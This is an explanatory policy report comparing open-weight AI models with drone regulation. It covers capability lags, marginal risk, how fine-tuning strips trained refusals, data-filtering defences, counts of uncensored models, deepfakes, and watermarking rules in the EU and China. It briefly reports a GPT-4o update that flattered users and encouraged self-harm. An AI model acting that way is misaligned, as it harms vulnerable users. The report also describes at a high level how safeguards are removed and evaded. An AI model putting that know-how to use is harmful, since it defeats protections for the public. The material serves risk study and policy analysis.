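At the 2026 World Cup, police usually dealt with a drone by walking to the pilot. But someone who misuses an AI model can be in another country, and a model running on a private computer sends out no signal that police could detect near the target.

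A break-in to a company's network leaves records of what the attacker did, but those records may not show whether the attacker used AI, or which model. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an assessment by independent experts, concludes that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models, according to a summary by the policy institute IISD. The FBI located fewer than a third of unlawful drone operators at major events. Investigators of AI misuse will probably do worse, because they have no nearby pilot to look for.

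### Expensive hardware and few developers

Kimi K3 is easy to copy but hard to run. Yotta Labs says that even eight processors with 192 gigabytes of memory each would not be enough, and recommends about two terabytes in total. *Kimi K3*, a guide from the hardware rental company Vast.ai, says that one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 processors, which have more memory, can run the model, but that owning such a server is too expensive for many teams. Both companies profit when people rent instead. Because people can rent, the hardware requirements limit where the strongest models run more than who can use them.

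A smuggler can build a drone in a workshop but can't train a model like Kimi K3 there. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic, an American developer of closed models, spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China.

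Washington has little direct power over open-weight models, because many of the most popular ones come from China. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. In August, eight of its ten most-used models by volume had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. American regulators had the same problem with DJI, but with open-weight models they would need several companies to cooperate instead of one.

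The OpenRouter figures also show that many people use open-weight models on servers run by companies that could look for misuse. But the figures leave out models run on private computers, just as Remote ID sensors miss drones that don't broadcast, and people with something to hide have the most reason to run a model privately.

Running a model privately takes some effort. In Mozilla's survey, developers named infrastructure costs more often than any other obstacle to using open models, and open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, so it has little reason to exaggerate these difficulties.

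### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best open-weight models have usually trailed the best closed ones by two to ten months, depending on how researchers measure the gap. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares scores on a general index of AI ability. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched a score that a closed model had reached 64 days earlier. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, 93 days after the closed model reached that score. The 64-day figure is better for estimating how quickly an ability spreads, and the 93-day figure is better for describing the current gap.

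Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated that the best open-weight models lagged behind closed models by an average of four months from January to May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date when no closed model was clearly better. The test was generous because it counted an open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of repeated estimates. When Epoch required the open model to score higher outright, the average lag rose to six months.

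Another calculation supports the longer figure. The average gap on Epoch AI's index was 8 points, and Epoch AI found that the best models had been improving by about 14 points a year. At that rate, an 8-point improvement takes about 7 months (8 ÷ 14 × 12).

The measured lag depends on the choice of tests too. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 sets of tests and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Epoch AI suspects that developers of open models tune them more aggressively to public tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. But CAISI judged GLM-5.2, from June 2026, to be similar overall to a closed model from December 2025.

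AISI put the lag in hacking ability at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released during most of 2025. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that the lag was 6 to 7 months for the newer GLM-5.3.

| Source | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | General | 175 days at release, 177 days on 3 December |
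| Epoch AI | Best available each day, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| Digital Watch, reporting CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

A model can also be close to the best overall but well behind on a particular skill. Raschka puts Kimi K3 only 95 days behind the best at its release, but AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested it and found it significantly weaker at hacking than the latest closed models.

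Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, argue that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 was released with the kind of hacking ability that Anthropic had announced in its closed model Claude Mythos Preview five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. Epoch AI's hacking index supports the broad point but puts GLM-5.3 slightly behind Mythos Preview, at 160 against 165. The best closed models had reached 171 by October.

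All these lags are counted from a closed model's public release or announcement. Developers may have had the same ability in private for months before that, and so more time to prepare than these lags. Anthropic used some of that time to give early access to Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 security flaws in important software.

Remote ID took eight years to go from Congress's request to full enforcement. If a rule for AI took as long, open-weight models would probably overtake today's best closed models within the first year.

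### When does a frontier ability reach a home computer?

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming processor costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Small models are more likely to be tuned for particular tests, so the real lag may have been somewhat longer.

A newer forecast suggests a longer wait. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on one gaming processor by late 2027. CAISI's comparison puts GLM-5.2 level with a closed model from December 2025, so that level of capability would take about two years to get from the best closed model to a home computer. Osman called his forecast conservative, and it is only one person's estimate. But Mozilla's figures also show a large gap. In September 2026 the best model that fitted on one processor scored 23 points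 below the overall leader, while the best that fitted on one server scored 10 points below it.

A reasonable guess is that an ordinary user who wants to run the model at home will have to wait one to two years. Someone who can rent a server can run it as soon as the weights are released.

Running costs are falling as well. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance had fallen by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack on a company network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for the closed models closest to it in performance.

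### Larger harms and ordinary uses

A drone can hit one aircraft, but a flaw in popular software exposes everyone who uses it. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, a browser with more than 200 million users. It used security fixes that had not yet reached those users. Each attack cost about $1,000, less than the average price of the larger drones imported from China. If that cost fell as fast as the price of AI performance in general, a year later an attack would cost $100 to $200.

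A working attack is still several steps from widespread harm. The attacker has to reach victims before they install the update that fixes the flaw, and defenders can use similar models to find flaws first. The worst-case harm from AI is probably greater than from a small drone, but also much harder to estimate.

The lawful uses are just as varied. Mozilla describes speech models for te reo Māori, the indigenous language of New Zealand, and a tool that farmers in East Africa use to diagnose diseased cassava leaves on a phone without a signal. AISI says some safety research needs access to the weights. A rule that allowed AI models only on monitored servers would block the cassava tool, which has to work offline.

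### What does one more release add?

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the harm they add beyond what people could already do with closed models and older tools such as web search. Counting all the harm people do with open-weight models would exaggerate the effect of releasing them, because some of it would have happened anyway. An estimate of marginal risk also has to account for existing defences.

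The same reasoning applies to drones. Suppose smugglers get 100 packages a month into a prison, 60 of them by drone. If, without drones, 40 of those 60 would still come through the gate or over the wall, the marginal effect of drones is 20 packages a month, and counting drone deliveries would overstate that effect threefold.

Marginal risk also depends on who uses the product. When DJI dropped its geofence, smugglers gained almost nothing because they could already buy or build drones without one, while careless pilots lost a safeguard. Releasing a model that is good at hacking probably adds the least capability for government hackers with their own tools and the most for people who have some skill but couldn't build an attack alone.

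People often disagree about what to compare an AI model's release with. If a closed model of equal ability already exists, the better comparison is with what an attacker could get from it in practice, because its developer can refuse requests and ban users. Comparing ability alone can make the added risk look too small. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* cites tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. For them, an equally capable open model without working safeguards could at most double the success rate. An unskilled attacker who nearly always failed against the closed model could gain much more.

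Small improvements can also add up to a large one. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.5 on Epoch AI's index in December 2025, Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January, and Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April. The increases were 1.7 and 3.4 points, while the uncertainty range for each score was about 10 points. A regulator who compared each release only with the one before might approve both Kimi models, although together they added about as much as the best models gain in four months. Comparing each release with the models available on a fixed date would avoid this, but the regulator would then attribute to the newest model risks that older ones had already created.

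The benefits to defenders should be weighed too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk, calls that overstated, because a hospital can't change its methods in a week as a criminal group can. Both could be right about different victims, since a technology company can use a new model to check its own code within days, but a hospital may wait months for a supplier to fix its equipment.

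### Why the drone comparison may mislead

A geofence only has to compare a drone's position with a map, whereas an AI model that refuses harmful requests has to judge the purpose of each request. The same question about a security flaw could come from the program's owner or a thief. DJI could have checked the FAA's records of who had permission to fly, but the developer of an open-weight model usually can't check who is asking. So drone measurements, such as the absence of flights in Tampa's Restricted Zones, can't predict how often an AI safeguard will work.

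Schneier's comparison of drone limits with copy protection on films and music may fit AI better than it fitted drones, because model weights are also files that people can copy perfectly. His readers replied that limits still stop people who don't know the rules. That reply is weaker for AI, because hardly anyone asks for a working attack on a browser by accident, whereas a drone pilot can easily fly near a hidden heliport without knowing it. Careless people can still do harm with AI, for example by giving an AI agent too much access to a company's systems, but a model that refuses harmful requests wouldn't necessarily stop them.

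The mix of violators could therefore matter more than any difference in the technology. In the earlier invented example, careless people committed 95 of every 100 violations, and a built-in limit prevented 32% of the harm. If careless people committed only 50 and determined violators committed the other 50, with everything else unchanged, the same limit would prevent 12% of the harm.

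## Do limits built into open-weight AI models hold?

DJI's geofence was a separate check that ran before the motors started. An AI model's refusals are harder to separate out, because training spreads them through the same parameters that hold its knowledge. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. This gives the model most of its knowledge, including facts the developer might prefer it not to have. In a much shorter second stage, the developer trains it on examples of good answers and refusals, or scores its answers and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring ones more likely.

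The second stage mostly changes what the model does with its knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into how AI models work, describes safety training as often acting like a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. Anyone who has the weights can cheaply weaken this wrapper by changing them. Developers of closed models also run filters on their own servers to check requests and answers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that users of open-weight models can easily disable such filters.

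### How trained refusals did under attack

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to about eight billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where 1 means a full, specific and convincing answer. It also required each tampered model to keep at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, since a model that answers everything badly is of little use to an attacker.

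Each of the 21 models failed under at least one kind of tampering, which pushed its score above 0.74. Undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, did no better in a shorter test. The scores measure how helpful the written answers look, not how much real harm someone could do with them.

Five of the 21 models had extra defences against tampering. The best known of these is TAR, from 2024. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the model so that the attack works less well. The published TAR model lowered the worst score by 0.12, but its accuracy on the general knowledge test was about 18%, compared with 45% for the same model without TAR. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. When Hossain and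 colleagues applied TAR themselves to three models, it helped slightly on one and had no effect on the other two.

According to Casper and colleagues, inventors of defences against hostile fine-tuning often report that their defences withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but other researchers have broken them within several hundred steps (a step is one adjustment of the parameters). Inventors naturally test their defences against the attacks they had in mind when designing them. Claims by makers of drone detectors have the same weakness.

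### Hiding an ability or never giving it

If a model never learned something, an attacker can't extract it by removing the safeguards around the model. Similarly, changing a drone's software won't let it lift a package too heavy for its motor.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they first removed documents containing two or more terms from a list of warning words. This strict filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A gentler version sent flagged documents from the final stage to a second program, which checked whether each was about the unwanted subject. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power for training.

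The researchers tested the models on fairly harmless questions that stand in for the dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-choice test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone and added a version in which the model doesn't see the choices together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Their general abilities did not suffer.

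The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of specialist text, more than ten times as much as models with defences added after pretraining could. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the strongest of the later defences.

Filtering failed when the researchers gave the model a document containing the answer, because the model could still use it. A defence called circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of a harmful topic, prevented this. But no combination of defences stopped an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little if an attacker can already find the right documents, though it might still help a beginner understand them.

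The researchers also admit that 300 million tokens is not very much. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about $136 at an assumed rental price of $4 per processor-hour. Getting the specialist text is probably a larger obstacle than the computing, since the public dataset they used and its companion tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Dangerous material might be even harder to collect, and nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

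### A stronger result from 2026

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found a way to slow relearning. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and filtered medical documents out of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that trained the model to be worse at predicting some of the removed text. They then fine-tuned the model on medical papers and counted how many tokens it needed before it could predict such papers as well as a model trained on the unfiltered text.

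The table shows results for their largest model, which has about one billion parameters. Loss measures how poorly a model predicts the right answer, so a higher figure is worse.

| Defence | Tokens needed to catch up | Compared with filtering alone | Rise in loss on biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million | 1 | 0.44 |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million | 2.2 times | 1.01 |
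| Filtering, then unlearning after pretraining | 0.15 million | 1.5 times | 1.13 |
| Filtering with DETER | 2.09 million | 20 times | 0.59 |

The advantage over filtering alone grew with model size, from 3 times at 113 million parameters to 20 times for this model. That is encouraging, but Kimi K3 is about 2,700 times larger, and the trend may not continue that far. The barrier is also low in absolute terms. Two million tokens is roughly 1.6 million words, or 16 long books, and needing that much text would stop hardly anyone who wanted to teach a model medicine.

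The filtered model in the first row caught up after 100,000 tokens, while the one in *Deep Ignorance* had not caught up after 300 million. These results may not conflict, because the two studies measured different things. A model can probably learn the vocabulary and style of medical papers quickly, and so get better at predicting them, long before it learns the specific facts tested in *Deep Ignorance*. Anyone who cites a token count as proof that a safeguard is durable should therefore say which test it comes from.

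### What lawful users lose

A lawful user who finds an open-weight model's refusals too strict can remove them, much as the Russian film company removed DJI's flight limits. Missing knowledge is harder to restore. A university laboratory that needs the missing biology has to collect specialist text and retrain the model, as an attacker would, and might find this too expensive.

Filters also remove harmless material. In the final training stage of *Deep Ignorance*, the word list flagged 9.4% of documents, but the second program judged only 5.0% to be about the unwanted subject. By that measure, nearly half of what the strict filter removed was harmless. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a developer must either let some dangerous text through or lose useful data. To remove biology more thoroughly, that paper's strict filter also took out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.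 The table shows that DETER caused the same kind of loss in biology, a subject Glarou and Jaggi wanted to keep.

For closed models, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests offering a filtered version to the public and a complete one to trusted users. DJI's unlock codes worked on a similar principle. The developer of an open-weight model could also give the complete weights to a few laboratories, but one leak would make them available to everybody.

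The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model needs no special facts to write insults or to try to help with a harmful request. Hacking is a difficult case because, as Casper and colleagues note, attack and defence draw on closely connected skills. A model that had never seen a security flaw would be poor at fixing one. Open-weight models have also recently shown some of their most worrying abilities in hacking, such as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox.

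The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences available but advises developers to combine it with others. Filtering is also limited because developers have to do it before training the model. And if a competitor releases an equally able model without filtering, an attacker will use that one instead, just as a smuggler can buy a drone without a geofence.

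### OpenAI's worst-case tests

A developer can also attack its own model before release and decide whether the result is acceptable. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it was about to publish. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI examined whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability in biology, chemistry or hacking. In biology, "High" means giving beginners meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI also examined whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

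In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on an open-weight model. They assumed the attacker had technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not train such a model from scratch. They first used training to bring the model's refusal rate close to 0%, with little loss of ability. Then they trained it further in biology and hacking, with access to a web browser.

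| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the extra training | Large gains on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | Small gains, within the margin of error |
| Compared with OpenAI's closed model o3 | One point better on one in-house test, worse on the others | Worse on every test where the scores differed |
| Compared with other open-weight models | Usually best, by a small margin | Not tested |

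OpenAI concluded that the model had not reached "High" capability and released it. Wallace and colleagues gave the other open-weight models in their comparison no hostile training. With it, those models would probably have scored higher, and gpt-oss would have added even less.

The tests are more useful as a method than as reassurance about later models. Every model failed the simulated attacks on company networks unless the testers gave it hints. The researchers attributed most failures in the hacking tests to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and abandoning promising approaches. The model passed the safety tests because it wasn't capable enough to be very dangerous, not because it refused to help. Models have improved a great deal at those general skills since 2025. A test before release also covers only the attack methods that exist at the time, while the weights stay in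 circulation and people keep inventing better tools to use with them.

OpenAI cut some biology datasets by about half before training gpt-oss, and this seems to have made little difference. The model did about as well in biology as a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that had seen all of the data. Halving a dataset is much milder than removing every flagged document, so the result doesn't refute *Deep Ignorance*. But it suggests that a developer's claim to have "filtered" its data means little unless the developer says how much it removed and what the model could still do afterwards.

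As far as Casper and colleagues know, OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only leading open-weight model whose developer has reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release. Most developers report only how the model behaves as supplied. Like testing a drone's geofence only with pilots who leave it on, this doesn't show whether the limits hold when someone tries to remove them.

### How many modified models are there?

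Outsiders can count modified models more easily than modified drones because people share the models on public websites. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 original models from which someone had deliberately removed the safeguards, and 8,164 repackaged copies, many compressed to run on home computers.

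Removing the limits has become much easier. People published about 89 original modified versions a month until a free tool automated the process in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. Modifying drones became easier in a similar way in 2017. People also repackage the modified models, which makes them hard to withdraw because copies of a deleted model usually remain under other accounts.

| What was counted | Number | Main weakness |
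|---|---|---|
| Drones with the Russian "1001" software, by March 2025 | About 200,000 | The developers' own claim |
| Original models with safeguards removed, by March 2026 | 3,471 | A language model sorted them, without human checks |
| Repackaged copies of such models | 8,164 | Same |
| Models tagged as having no safeguards, July 2026 | More than 6,500 | Relies on uploaders' tags |
| "Uncensored" models in a broader count, by March 2025 | 11,598, with about 179 million downloads | Includes models that never had safeguards |

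The July figure comes from *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The last row comes from *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), which reports an average of 15,461 downloads per model. Multiplying the two figures gives the total. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* includes early models such as GPT-J, released before developers routinely trained models to refuse, so the downloads overstate the demand for models with safeguards removed.

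The drone and AI numbers are not directly comparable. A service centre had to modify each drone separately, but one person can modify a model once for everyone who downloads it. Downloads are therefore the closer match to modified drones. However, one person or automated program may download the same model many times, and people also share copies that no website counts.

How people use models without safeguards is harder to observe. 10a Labs also found 1,643 publicly shared applications that use or recommend such models, and classified 25% of the applications as openly malicious. General chatbots were the most common type, at 37%. Many people who want a model without safeguards may simply dislike refusals.

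### Sexual deepfakes

The clearest evidence of harm from commodity AI concerns fake images of real people, especially sexual ones. For *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt studied Civitai, a website where people share modified versions of open-weight image generators. They collected every version tagged "Celebrity", almost all of which were designed to produce realistic pictures of a particular person.

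They found 34,439 of these versions, which were downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Only 2,804 people had uploaded them, so each uploader's versions were downloaded about 5,300 times on average. Half of the uploaders had shared only one version, and one user had shared 975. Some of the people depicted were little known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

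The researchers looked more closely at two families of image generators on Civitai and Hugging Face, and labelled 2,083 versions as deepfake models based on their names and descriptions. Of these, 96% depicted women. Only 0.2% of the "Celebrity" versions were tagged "nude", but 14.5% were tagged "sexy". Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people on its own pages, so uploaders had a reason to be vague about what their models were for.

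The researchers counted models and downloads and did not generate any images. One download could produce thousands of images or none. They cite surveys in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and 13% of British teenagers had experienced one. Those surveys don't separate images made with open-weight models from those made with commercial apps. But Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

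The timing also suggests that one more open-weight release can add to the supply of deepfake tools. When a better open-weight image generator, Flux, came out in August 2024, uploads of "Celebrity" versions jumped. By December, 44% of the Flux versions sampled on Civitai were made to depict real people. Closed generators could make pictures of similar quality, but their filters often made deepfakes harder to produce.

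This case also shows that leaving knowledge out of a model won't work when people can easily add it later. These generators had mostly never learned what a particular private person looks like, but someone could teach them with a small set of photographs and about 15 minutes of training on a good home computer. Withholding biology may work better because the missing text is specialised and expensive to collect, whereas photographs of almost anyone are online. Civitai has since banned deepfakes of real people, and *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) says about 5,000 of the models then moved to Hugging Face.

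### Do safeguards still stop careless users?

Developers can reply that refusals still work on everyone who uses the model without modifying it, and that they were never meant to stop a determined attacker. DJI made much the same argument about its flight limits.

Some of the evidence supports built-in limits. On one of OpenAI's tests, with long questions about biological threats, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After it was trained not to refuse, it scored above human experts. The refusals had kept that ability from anyone who hadn't tampered with the model or tricked it. But in the hacking tests, the unmodified model never refused. Those were legal training exercises, so a refusal would have been a mistake, but the same skills work on a real target.

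The reply is weaker for people who adapt a model to their own work. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data also made models more willing to answer harmful requests. A company that trains a model on its customer emails could weaken the safeguards without knowing it, then offer the model to the public. Tamper-resistant training may be more useful against such accidents than against attackers. In a mild test, with at most 64 steps of fine-tuning and only 2% harmful data, a defence called Booster cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, but another's only to 0.41. Filtering did better still in *Deep Ignorance*, where harmless fine-tuning did not restore the missing knowledge.

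Opportunists are a bigger problem for the developers' argument. They don't need to remove safeguards, because thousands of modified models are ready to download and many applications come with one already selected. New applications of this kind rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. A careless person can also end up with a model without safeguards by installing a popular chatbot. If refusals mainly stop people who would have done little damage, they could prevent most violations but only a small share of the harm, as in the invented drone example.

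Careless users also depend on developers to fix a model's faults. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version, and every user got the correction without doing anything. Users of an open-weight model would have to notice the corrected version and replace their own copies, and careless users are the least likely to do that.

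## Can AI agents and AI-made content be identified?

Remote ID doesn't limit what a drone can do, but it may help police find the pilot. Governments and companies are trying the same approach with AI. They can mark the pictures and text a model produces, or give identifiers to AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks online. Companies that sell access to models or computers can also check who their customers are.

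| Mark | Who attaches it | Who reads it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible label | The app, or the person who publishes the content | Anyone | Viewers have to judge for themselves |
| Record stored in the file | The app that made or edited the file | Platforms, and people with checking software | Usually nothing, since a real photo may have no record either |
| Invisible watermark | The model's developer or the app | Whoever has the matching detector | Platforms fall back on software that guesses |
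| Signed web request | The company that runs the agent | The website | The website may take the agent for a person |
| Customer record | The model or cloud provider | That provider, and police with legal authority | The provider can refuse service |

### How content marks work

The simplest hidden mark is a line of text in an image file that names the program that made the picture. Under C2PA, an industry specification, the program also signs this record cryptographically so that others can verify it. But social media platforms often strip such records when people share a picture (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025, *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*).

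An invisible watermark is part of the content itself. In a picture, it is a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels, and in text, it is a slight bias in the model's choice of words.

Text watermarks need long passages to be detected reliably. In a simplified example, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two halves at every step, and the model picks from the favoured half 60% of the time instead of 50%. A 200-token passage would contain about 120 favoured tokens instead of 100. A detector with a cut-off of 120 would wrongly flag about 0.3% of human-written passages of this length and miss nearly half of the watermarked ones.

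In a 50-token text, the model would produce about 30 favoured tokens instead of the 25 expected by chance, and a human would reach 30 one time in ten. To return the false-alarm rate to 0.3%, the model would have to pick from the favoured half 70% of the time, which would distort the writing more. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the drafters of the EU's marking code set a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, because watermarking harms the quality of very short texts.

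Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would watermark their text. The watermark shows only that Claude probably helped to write the text, and can't be traced to a person, an organisation or a chat. Detecting it is like learning a drone's make, which is much less informative than its Remote ID serial number.

### How many image generators mark their pictures?

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 widely used image generators. They made at least two pictures with each, then searched the files, the documentation and any published code for machine-readable marks. They found such marks in 19 of the 50 systems (38%).

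| Type of system | Tested | With a machine-readable mark |
|---|---|---|
| The model developer's own app | 10 | 8 |
| Apps that use another company's model through a paid connection | 15 | 6 |
| Models and apps hosted on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| Apps that use others' models under their own brand | 15 | 3 |

Even 38% overstates how many systems mark their pictures reliably. Five of the 19 systems marked only some of their pictures, and another six relied entirely on file records, which are easy to remove. But the figure could also be too low, because the researchers may have missed watermarks that the companies did not disclose. Only nine systems added a visible label, and in five of those the user could remove it, in some cases by paying.

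The low figure for Hugging Face matters most for open-weight models. Several developers whose models appear there add watermarks in their own products. But most systems add the watermark in a separate step after the model has made the picture, so whoever runs the model can skip that step. If the watermark were built into the model's parameters, users who didn't want it would have to remove it, and experience with trained refusals suggests that some would.

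### Europe's marking duty

The audit came before any European duty to mark content, so it provides a baseline rather than a measure of compliance. The EU's AI Act now requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), this has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that reached the market on or after that date, and since 2 December to older ones. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

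Separate rules, described in the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), require publishers to clearly label deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest, and require that users know when they are talking to a chatbot. The code of practice is voluntary and sets out practical ways to comply. It has 190 signatories, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. They include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Black Forest Labs, the developer of the open-weight image generator Flux.

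The provider of an app or other finished system must mark the content it generates. Open-source apps are not exempt. Rijsbosch and colleagues conclude that a developer who only publishes a model has no such duty, and that end users have no obligations under the Act. Someone who runs a downloaded image generator at home with the watermarking step removed would therefore probably not be breaking the marking rule.

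Many of the apps are also hard for European authorities to reach. Of the 40 systems in the audit that were not on Hugging Face, only three had a provider listed in an EU country. American regulators had similar trouble with the sellers of look-alike drones, who ignored their letters.

Enforcement has barely begun. Poland opened the EU's first fully established national AI enforcement office on 28 October, and common technical standards for marking and detection are still unfinished, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026).

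Marks also can't prevent every harm. A sexual deepfake can humiliate the person in it even if everyone knows it is fake. The EU has separately banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. That ban also took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

### China's first year of labels

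China has more experience. Since 1 September 2025, AI services there have had to put a hidden label in every file they generate, with the provider's name or code and an identification number for the content. They must also add a visible label if the content could mislead the public. App stores have to check that apps comply, social media platforms have to look for unlabelled AI content, and users have to declare any AI content they post.

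*Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), a study from the Oxford China Policy Lab (OCPL), looked at the results after almost ten months. AI services generally label their output, but some charge for output without a visible label. ByteDance's image generator Dreamina puts watermarks on free users' pictures but not on paying users' pictures. The law allows this if the provider has an agreement with the user and keeps records. ByteDance's overseas video service, Seedance 2.0, adds no watermark by default, and people in China can still access it.

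The platforms have struggled more. In June 2026, during a new enforcement campaign, the study still found many obviously AI-made videos without labels on WeChat and Rednote, two of the country's large platforms. Once a file has lost its hidden label, a platform has to rely on software that guesses from the content. Commercial detectors correctly identified 91% of fully AI-made images but only 55% of real images that AI had partly altered. Detectors trained on one model's images can also lose up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on images from newer models.

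False positives hurt people who did nothing wrong. Platforms have flagged human artists' work as possibly AI-made so often that some artists now livestream themselves drawing to prove the work is theirs. OCPL suggests that such mistakes also increase demand for the free tools and paid services that remove labels.

Nobody has published a reliable rate of compliance with China's labelling rules. China's regulator reported removing 960,000 problematic items in one two-month campaign, and Chinese users upload more than 130 million videos a day. These figures don't give a compliance rate, because the campaign also covered other violations and many uploads involve no AI. The rules specify details such as the size of a visible label but set no binding standard for how much unlabelled content a platform must catch.

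The regulator does punish companies. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026) reports that it penalised the apps Dreamina, CapCut and Maoxiang for labelling failures in April 2026. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reports that the measures included inquiries, warnings and orders to fix the problem, and that the authorities also punished the individuals responsible.

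### Identifiers for AI agents

An agent can buy goods, send emails or break into a computer without producing any content that can carry a watermark. To trace what it did, investigators need to know which agent acted and for whom.

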